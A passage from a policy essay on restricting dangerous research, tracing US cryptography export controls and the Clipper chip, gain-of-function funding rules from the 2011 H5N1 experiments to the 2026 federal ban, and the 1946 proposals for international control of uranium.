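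The NSA had also weakened encryption at home. When the government adopted its Data Encryption Standard in 1977, critics said the 56-bit key was too short and suspected the NSA of interfering. Inman called the charge "totally false" in 1979. Declassified documents later showed that the agency had pressed IBM, the cipher's designer, for a 48-bit key, and that the two had compromised on 56. Other changes the NSA suggested strengthened the cipher against a form of attack that few people outside the agency then knew about. Researchers who had been told the agency did not interfere had little reason to trust its later proposals.

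The most controversial of those was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. AT&T was about to sell an encrypted telephone to the public, and the Justice Department feared it would make legal wiretaps useless. Clipper offered strong encryption, with an 80-bit key, but gave police a way to decrypt calls. ACM describes how it worked. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two halves, each stored at a different federal agency. When two people began a call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key for it. Each chip encrypted that temporary key with its permanent one and transmitted the result, with a chip identifier, ahead of the conversation. Police with a court order could record the call, read the identifier, collect both halves of the permanent key, and use them to recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

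Almost everyone who sent written comments on the plan opposed it. The cipher was classified, so outside experts could not test it. Buyers also had to trust the government with a copy of their keys, which foreign customers had no reason to do. The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994 anyway, and AT&T put it in its telephone, but Clipper never sold widely. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could send a false version of the data meant for the police and still have the encryption work.

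The administration then offered looser export limits in exchange for access to keys. In 1995 it proposed easing exports of 64-bit software if an approved third party held a copy of the key. From 1997 companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a system for recovering keys. The government was now using export licences to shape what Americans could buy, since few firms wanted to make separate products for domestic and foreign customers.

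### Copies, books and floppy disks

Published information was exempt from export licensing, and programmers learned to use this exemption. In 1989 Xerox refused to let its employee Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from the Cornell symposium, submit a paper on new encryption methods to a journal. John Gilmore, a programmer in San Francisco, heard about it from Merkle. According to Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, the NSA had threatened to stop doing business with a division of Xerox. This account is second-hand and gives only one side. Gilmore had a copy of the paper because Xerox had been handing it out for months. He posted the text online, offered printed copies for $10, and pointed out that since anyone could now buy it, anyone could export it.

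In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption. He released it free, somebody put it on the internet, and people around the world were soon using it. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating Zimmermann for illegal export, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then a conviction could not have recalled the program. MIT Press had meanwhile printed PGP's entire source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition to rebuild a newer version, which they could distribute without having exported any software.

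The State Department's own decisions made the rule look arbitrary. In 1994 it let anyone export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included the source code of several ciphers, but required a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. Having to type in a few hundred lines is a small obstacle to foreign governments, which were the NSA's main concern, although officials could argue that the disk was more convenient for foreign users.

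### Is publishing code protected speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, communicated ideas to other scientists. If so, the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it takes place. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that American courts presume such bans to be unconstitutional and allow them only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

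A federal district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one. The panel limited its decision to source code that a scientist used to express ideas, under rules that gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave the applicant no right to go to court. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher therefore describe *Bernstein* as persuasive but not binding.

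Another appeals court decided a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, in 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The more a rule targets what a program does rather than what it expresses, the more likely it is to survive a First Amendment challenge.

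The legal question is still open and now extends to AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write to train AI models, since people read and discuss them much as they did Snuffle. They doubt that it protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea. The distinction is sensible, but *Bernstein* gives it limited support because the panel did not settle how to treat code that only a machine can read.

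### Why the government gave way

Congress had asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to study cryptography policy. Kenneth Dam, a law professor who chaired the study committee, released its report in May 1996. In his *Opening Statement* (Dam, 1996), he warned that without proper safeguards, criminals and corporate spies could get at financial transactions, medical records and company secrets. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* found it surprising that such a panel concluded that arms-control rules were "not adequate to support the information security requirements of an information society".

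The committee recommended loosening export controls without abolishing them, and making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. Unlike the academics of 1981, most of its members had obtained security clearances. They concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without the classified details. This made it much harder for officials to tell critics that they would think differently if they knew what the NSA knew.

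The administration moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996, and two years later allowed 56-bit exports without requiring companies to promise key recovery. In September 1999 it announced it would lift most of the remaining limits. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government.

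Several pressures worked against export controls on cryptography. PGP had shown that a program could not be recalled once a single copy was released. Foreign firms could sell encryption products that American firms could not export, and RSA was already part of international banking standards. Online shopping then gave millions of people a reason to want encryption and software companies a reason to lobby for it. The courts also threatened to strike down the licensing of source code altogether.

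Commercial demand probably determined when the government relaxed its export controls. Although PGP and foreign ciphers had been available since the early 1990s, the government kept the controls for most of the decade. They still mattered because few people bothered to install a separate encryption program, and the controls determined what encryption came built into ordinary American software. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) warned that ending the controls would not guarantee American firms a foreign market, since new products take time to spread, but companies still wanted the chance to compete for one.

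The export controls eroded because officials came to believe that the controls were becoming less effective and more burdensome. Nobody had shown that strong encryption abroad did less harm to intelligence than the NSA had feared in 1977.

In 2026 the Commerce Department still controls encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits, but exporters can ship most mass-market ones without a licence if they classify the products themselves and report to the government where required. Certain items, such as codebreaking tools and some network equipment, need a government review or a licence, especially for sale to foreign governments. Much stricter rules apply to embargoed countries. Published source code is generally free of control, and since 2021 the government has required notification only if the cryptography is non-standard. Ciphers designed for military use are still on the Munitions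 List.

### Would restraint have been better?

The case against restraint is that it would have left civilian computers exposed. Hellman told Stanford's lawyer in 1977 that poor commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. A 1981 study published by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, predicted that existing policy would lead to growing losses in civilian systems and too little basic research on protecting them. Long-distance telephone calls were already travelling unencrypted by microwave, and the Soviet Union had reportedly listened to American grain dealers before making huge purchases in the early 1970s.

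The export limits also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an eavesdropper tricked a browser and a website into using the weak keys that the 1990s rules had allowed. Many websites still supported those keys 15 years after the rules had gone, so limits meant to expose foreign users had made Americans less safe as well.

Inman has largely come to agree with this view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak civilian security can cause.

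Intelligence agencies did lose some of their advantage. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, correctly predicted that the "surest hardship" would be the spread of knowledge that only the agencies had possessed. Messages that anyone with an antenna could once have read are now encrypted by default. The loss is hard to estimate because the agencies do not disclose which messages they failed to read. Some of it would have occurred without any academic papers. Kahn observed in 1979 that cheap electronics had already put excellent cipher machines within reach of more countries, and that codebreaking was yielding less as a result.

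The damage also came more slowly than the NSA expected. Inman recalled that for years there was "no demand" for strong encryption outside governments, so the agency lost access to less foreign traffic than his staff had projected. Users also made mistakes that left their messages readable. The ACM panel named Crypto AG of Switzerland as an established foreign seller of voice encryption, but journalists revealed in 2020 that the CIA had secretly owned the company for decades and rigged many of its machines. Bomgardner concludes that the NSA went on doing its job successfully, but the essay was written for the agency's own history centre to honour Diffie, so it was unlikely to conclude otherwise.

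On the evidence available, open publication did more good than harm. Hellman is less comfortable with how he came to support it. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that at the height of the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and followed his ego, believing that he would never have more influence on society. He recognised the danger in this only later, when he watched a documentary about the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

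## Attaching conditions to research money: gain-of-function experiments

The National Science Foundation put a review clause in Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant, but the clause played a small part in the dispute over cryptography because people with a computer could write ciphers without federal money. Research on dangerous pathogens, by contrast, needs expensive laboratories, and in the United States much of it depends on NIH grants. Influenza researchers first restrained themselves with a voluntary pause that began in January 2012. Since then, the US government has limited such work mainly by choosing what to fund.

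### The bird flu experiments of 2011

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that people sometimes catch from close contact with infected birds. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that it killed about 60 per cent of the people who had it in the early 2000s, compared with 1.1 per cent for COVID-19 in the United States. H5N1 does not spread easily from person to person, which has so far kept it from causing a pandemic.

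Two groups with NIH funding studied whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. In 2011 it emerged that both had made forms of the virus that could, which was a clear case of gain-of-function research.

The researchers wanted to know what H5N1 would need to spread among mammals. They thought the answer could help countries decide which bird outbreaks to stamp out first and help scientists check whether existing drugs and vaccines would work. Others were alarmed that the altered viruses existed. If one escaped and spread among humans as it had among laboratory animals, it could start a pandemic, and nobody could ethically test whether it would spread that way. Publishing a full account might also help terrorists or encourage less careful laboratories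 to repeat the work.

### Whether to print the papers

The argument began in December 2011, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, urged *Science* and *Nature* to leave key parts out of the two papers. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, according to *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Its members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, but six of the 18 voted against including certain details of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full, Kawaoka's in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

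Michael Osterholm, who sat on the board and directed the Minnesota centre, still thought in 2013 that officials had not tried every way of sharing such details only with people who needed them. Gregory Breit's committee had done this with fission papers in 1940, but it dealt with a small group of American physicists who had come to see secrecy as part of a war effort. Flu researchers and health officials in many countries could claim to need the H5N1 details, which would probably have leaked if shared that widely.

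Censoring the papers would also have done nothing to prevent an accident, because the viruses were already in the laboratories. A funder, however, can refuse to pay for an experiment before anyone does it.

### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

In January 2012, while the board's first recommendation still stood, flu researchers announced a voluntary halt to experiments on how H5N1 spreads between mammals. Forty scientists eventually joined, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and Richard Webby of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis. They wanted to give governments and other scientists time to discuss the risks, and expected this to take 60 days. Like the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA, the pause covered only a narrow class of work.

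The 40 signatories ended the pause on 23 January 2013 with a letter in both journals. They supported resuming work only in countries that had dealt with the safety questions. At a press briefing, the researchers said it was not entirely clear which countries qualified, but they named the Netherlands, the European Union in principle, and China. Canada required the highest level of laboratory containment. Japan and the United States had not finished reviewing their rules.

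The people bound by the pause had themselves decided when it had served its purpose. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called their decision "premature and irresponsible". He pointed out that nobody independent had compared the risks with the benefits, and that scientists and funders involved in the work had dominated the official meetings about it. An editorial in *Nature* welcomed the closer scrutiny the pause had brought but agreed that an independent assessment was "still lacking".

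The signatories replied that they had met their aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. They had wanted to explain the public health benefits, describe the safeguards and give governments time to review their policies. Webby said a halt was no longer needed because many countries had now reviewed their policies. Kawaoka said the benefits outweighed the risks. Fouchier said they had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long it would take.

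Their reply is partly fair, because the pause held for about six times as long as they had promised and CIDRAP reported no breach. But its aims were discussion and review, so the signatories could meet them without anyone showing that the experiments were less dangerous than critics feared. Webby said the biggest lesson was that scientists needed to better highlight the benefits of their work, which suggests he saw the problem partly as one of persuasion.

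Events then showed how much more control a funder had. Fouchier planned to restart his H5N1 work within weeks, except for the part NIH paid for. Kawaoka, who had signed the same letter, had to wait until US agencies finished their guidelines.

### Funding rules from 2013 to 2017

The first American rules came a month later. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two documents on 21 February 2013 for researchers who worked with H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins. In 2014 the government gave universities some of the responsibility. If a project involving any of 15 listed pathogens raised concerns, the university had to evaluate it and report its view, or risk losing federal money. According to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*, officials had recently checked a few hundred such projects and found only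 a handful that needed special attention.

In October 2014, after several unrelated safety incidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID) sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects that it thought the pause covered. The government also commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to carry out the kind of risk-benefit study that critics had asked for in 2013. NSABB (2016) describes the study as one step towards a policy that would replace the pause.

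The White House issued guidance for that policy in January 2017, and in December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework that allowed funding to resume. Agencies such as NIH had to refer any proposal that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one made more contagious or more deadly. A department-level panel then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the agency, which did not have to follow the advice.

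By January 2023 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Defenders of the framework could take the small number as a sign that very little research was dangerous enough to need review, while critics suspected that NIH was not referring projects it should have.

The framework made it hard to tell who was right. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, recommended that HHS define a standard for "reasonably anticipated", because two officials could read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it. HHS had not published its panel's assessments or said how many projects researchers withdrew after referral, so outsiders could not judge whether the panel was strict. The department argued that confidentiality allowed reviewers to be candid,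 and publishing details of a dangerous proposal could create a risk. In January 2026, GAO's *High Risk Research* found that HHS still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks and benefits, or how many projects involved these pathogens.

The best-known dispute over a borderline case concerned an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there put surface proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Some critics said this work should have fallen under the 2014 pause and then gone to the 2017 panel. Others answered that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied. Everyone agreed on what the researchers had done but not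 on whether it counted as an enhancement, and NIH, which had funded the work, made the decision.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the argument much more political. In a December 2024 report, the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably emerged from a laboratory or research accident, while the minority wrote in its own report that a natural origin was also plausible.

Wolinetz (2024) defended the US system before a Senate committee, calling it imperfect but "arguably" the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. That may be true, but a comparison with other countries does not show that the system caught the projects it was meant to catch.

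### A policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House merged the rules on dual-use research with the 2017 framework. Researchers and universities would have had to review work with many more agents, and the riskiest projects would still have gone to a department-level panel. The new rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long called for stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would grade the policy "A minus". He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn little about the risky projects.

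Funding agencies would still have decided which of their own projects needed the stricter review. An official who has chosen a project and wants it to succeed has a reason to decide that the rules don't cover it, and sending it to a panel means delay and extra work.

The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) adds that the order called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal money, which earlier policies had not covered. On 7 May NIH said it would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June it told grantees to identify and report any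 such work in their existing projects by the end of the month.

In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reported that even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list, because it contained almost no work on viruses and included bacterial and fungal projects that posed little risk to the public. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

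Accounts conflict on how NIH chose the projects. Ebright accused officials who managed virology grants of nullifying the order by failing to report projects that clearly qualified. An NIH statement, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, partly supports him. According to the statement, NIAID staff identified projects that might qualify, then used their own judgement to shorten the list before NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit all of it. NIH did not say that the restored projects were the virus experiments Ebright had in mind. In both accounts, the people who knew the grants best could weaken a presidential order by leaving projects off the list.

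The science office missed its deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH before it let him go in August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The government released the replacement policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

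### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home or abroad. Earlier rules had sent the riskiest work to a panel that could approve it. An experiment now meets the definition if it passes two tests. The first is whether it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful (this includes creating mirror organisms)
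- disrupting immunity, or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

The second test is whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that costs farmers their export markets. This test matters because many ordinary experiments pass the first. A researcher studying drug resistance in a harmless laboratory microbe may make it more resistant, but this is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the building.

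Neither test uses a list of named pathogens. A list is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover organisms that nobody thought to include. The new approach avoids this gap by assessing experiments on what they might lead to, so the people who apply it need to use much more judgement.

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies can fund it only after an outside review and with a plan to keep it from becoming the prohibited kind. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern outside the United States.

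### Who certifies, and who checks

The policy gives the first decision to the scientist who leads the project, as NIH's guidelines did in 1976, but adds several checks.

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposed work meets either definition.
2. An official at the university or company certifies that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.
3. If the work may qualify, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits before applying. They must produce a fuller assessment and a safety plan if an agency wants to fund it.
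4. A single review body for the whole government examines the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.
5. If the agency funds the project, the institutional committee reviews it at least once a year. Scientists who find that their work may have become prohibited must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The review body is only partly independent. Federal agencies set it up, and its members include government officials, but all members must be free of conflicts of interest and the body serves all agencies instead of one. Agencies must also send it the researchers' statements, including those in which a scientist says that the work does not qualify, whereas the 2017 panel saw only what a funder chose to refer.

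Each year the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the negative statements at random. If a researcher made one false statement a year, the chance of avoiding an audit for four years would be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, at the full 25 per cent rate. At a rate of 5 per cent it would be about 81 per cent. The policy sets a maximum but no minimum, so the deterrent depends on how many audits the body has the staff to do and whether its auditors can recognise a false statement.

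Violators can lose their current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also hold their employer responsible, which gives a university with hundreds of other grants good reason to watch its scientists. Every award must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording points to the False Claims Act, under which a person who knowingly gets federal money through a false statement can owe three times what the government lost.

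Much of this system did not exist when the government announced it. Agencies had 90 days from 20 July to set up the review body and 120 days to tell institutions how to comply. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already flagged stayed on hold until the review body and the guidance were ready. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes for its researchers, still told them to watch for agency guidance. By then, some scientists had waited about 16 months to learn whether their suspended work was prohibited.

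### The case for the ban

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, thinks gain-of-function research is dangerous and offers little benefit. When the president signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy a "paradigm shift" in federal oversight because it adopted a risk-based framework backed by strong enforcement, accountability and transparency. He noted that the government had never explicitly prohibited such work before.

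This argument depends mostly on the size of the worst outcome. Suppose a year of experiments in one laboratory had a one in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed 10 million people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, which few laboratories could justify. If the chance were one in 100 million, it would be one death every ten years, and a modest improvement in vaccines could easily outweigh that.

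Nobody knows which figure is closer, because reporting rules for laboratory accidents vary with the agent and the source of money, and no single database collects the reports. Some researchers conclude that a risk-benefit assessment cannot settle the question. Others reply that engineers in other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data. Osterholm warned that "all we have to do is be wrong once," though he thought the H5N1 work was worth doing.

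Supporters of a ban add that safer methods could provide many of the same benefits. Scientists can study weakened viruses, develop vaccines that work against many strains, or learn to make new vaccines faster. People far from the laboratory also bear the risk without having agreed to it, so some ethicists would allow the experiments only if no safer method could provide the same benefits.

### Virologists' objections

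Many virologists argue that safer methods are not good enough because they can only suggest that a wild virus might become able to cause a pandemic, while a gain-of-function experiment can prove it. They also say that knowing which mutations matter helps officials judge new strains and decide which vaccines to prepare. They are probably right about proof, but health officials rarely need it before acting. For example, governments can stockpile H5N1 vaccine because the virus is deadly and keeps infecting people, without waiting for proof that it can spread through the air.

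The objection to the policy's breadth is stronger. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the broad categories to hinder the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government invest in safe facilities and training. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who thought the policy was meant "to put a chill" on all infectious disease research.

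Lipsitch, who favours tighter control, could not predict how strict the policy would be, saying that officials might implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". This is partly because a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. The policy prohibits dangerous research outright, but the footnote leaves room to argue that a useful experiment is not dangerous research. A university lawyer and a virologist could therefore disagree about whether the same project is allowed.

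Researchers and hospital staff questioned whether another committee was needed. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, said that before creating one the government should identify "what specific gap it fills". Oversight since 2017 has arguably left such a gap. Funders decided which of their own projects deserved scrutiny, three proposals in about five years received it, and outsiders could not check the rest.

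That record supports independent review more than such a broad ban. The case for refusing money is strongest for experiments that could make a deadly virus spread easily among people, because one accident could kill millions. It is much weaker for research on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. The 40 suspensions of 2025 suggest that a broad definition can stop lower-risk research without reliably stopping the most dangerous experiments.

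### What money can enforce

The H5N1 pause bound only the scientists who signed it, and only for as long as they chose, whereas a funder's conditions bind everyone who takes the money, including scientists who think the rules are foolish. Funders can require written statements, inspect records and punish false ones. They can also keep a project stopped after its leader has decided that it is safe. The 40 signatories had no such powers over a colleague who broke the pause.

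Funders can also regulate work they do not pay for, if it takes place at an institution that needs their grants. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines apply to all recombinant DNA research at an institution that accepts NIH money for any of it. The 2026 policy is milder on this point, since universities with federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous gain-of-function research that others pay for and report it to the government every year, but may continue it.

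Rules made under these powers can change when the government does. Between 2014 and 2026, American virologists worked under a pause, a review framework, another pause and then a ban, while a further policy was dropped the day before it was due to start. None of these changes required a vote in Congress. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill senators reintroduced in 2025, would create a board with the final say over federal money for high-risk life sciences research. Such a law would be harder for the next president to reverse.

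### Where a funder's reach ends

Privately funded research is the largest gap. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector. The 2026 policy does not prohibit privately funded gain-of-function research, and acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all of it would take a new law. The government "strongly" encourages companies without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. It warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for grants or contracts, which is little threat to a company that never intends to apply.

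Some existing law applies regardless of who funds the research. Laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they possess, use or transfer any pathogen or toxin on its list of especially dangerous ones, and HHS can fine those that break the rules. In 2023 the programme had 226 registered organisations and 8,599 registered people. But it covers only the agents on its list, so it can miss a new organism that the broader funding policy would cover.

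Purely computational research is also outside the ban, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country of concern. The policy applies once someone asks for federal money to build a designed agent. This exempts a great deal of harmless modelling, but it also means a scientist could design a dangerous virus with a federal grant and someone else could make it with private money. The White House science office plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

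Foreign governments can ignore American grant conditions. If the United States stops paying for an experiment, scientists may do it in a country with weaker safeguards, where an escaped virus would be just as dangerous to Americans. Ebright, by contrast, feared in 2025 that officials would restrict only work in China and other countries of concern. He called that a "tragic error" because the same experiment was "just as likely to cause a pandemic" in the United States.

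## Controlling scarce inputs: uranium and made-to-order DNA

A scientist with private money can ignore the conditions on a federal grant, but still needs materials. If only a few suppliers provide something the work requires, whoever controls that supply can limit the work, even if the knowledge behind it is public. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling advanced chips this way.

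Controlling an input works only if there are few enough suppliers to watch and users have no easy substitute. Someone must also be able to detect unauthorised use, because otherwise the rule will restrain only honest people.

### Why uranium looked controllable

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee enlisted five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Three others were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The fifth was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he was the main author of the resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report.

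*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that its consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with its material. One estimate was that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The work would be dreary, and their hosts would resent them. They would also fall behind the science, which would make it hard to search for types of factory they didn't know about.

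Controlling uranium offered a way to contain nuclear weapons because no other natural substance could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could be turned into a nuclear explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of either element seemed to occur only in special geological conditions, and few industries used uranium or thorium. The consultants wanted arrangements that would stay valid for the next decade or two. They thought that if other materials became usable later, adding them to a working system would be easier than creating one from nothing.

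General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was already trying to exploit the same scarcity for the United States and its allies. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes the trust he led as an attempt to control the world market in uranium ore. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (December 1945), Groves reported that the trust's member nations controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries then producing uranium. But he added that 40 per cent of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop were in Sweden. Ord thinks lasting control was impossible because low-grade ore is so abundant.

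Groves believed the Soviet Union could not quickly exploit its own poor ores without a revolution in extraction techniques (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Its scientists had been prospecting for radioactive minerals since early in the century (Mellor, 2021, *Soviet uranium boosters*). Ord reports that uranium captured in Germany also brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. Uranium had seemed scarce partly because few people had much reason to look for it. Once governments offered incentives, prospectors found more than 20,000 uranium occurrences in North America alone (Hansen, *Trends in Uranium Supply*).

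### A mine as a warning

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also run every plant that separated uranium-235 and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity. Only the Authority could study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some kinds of power reactor, mostly under licence.

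This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If a treaty allowed mining for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out where the ore was going. Barnard and colleagues' plan would make the opening of a mine by anyone but the Authority a "red light", whatever explanation the owner gave. A country might still hide one site, but the consultants thought it could not hide every step from mining to bomb-making on a threatening scale.

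The Authority's plants would be tempting to seize, and the consultants did not expect guards to stop a determined government. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar facilities on theirs. Power reactors under national control would run on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have altered to make it unsuitable for bombs. A country that diverted this fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

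The estimate relied on denaturing, which soon proved a weak point. In April, the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced that Groves had convened leading bomb scientists to assess how much safety denaturing provided. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the kind of denaturing the report assumed is not technically possible.

The plan called for the United States to give up its advantages in stages but did not say when American bomb production had to stop. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the information needed for the first negotiations might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb project.

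### Baruch's version and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) considers automatic punishment a much bigger step than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a very different plan.

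| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Authority owns or leases them | Authority has "dominion", but private companies can mine | No international ownership |
| Violations | A warning, to which other countries decide how to respond | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law; veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up at a later, unspecified stage | Disposed of once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

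Baruch's looser arrangement for mines was a significant change. If private companies could lawfully mine uranium, a mine's existence would no longer prove that something was wrong, and the Authority would again have to track the ore.

Baruch's opposition to a veto over punishing violations gained little. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the remaining countries could respond however they liked. The final sanction was war, which would be just as dangerous under any voting rule.

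On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*.

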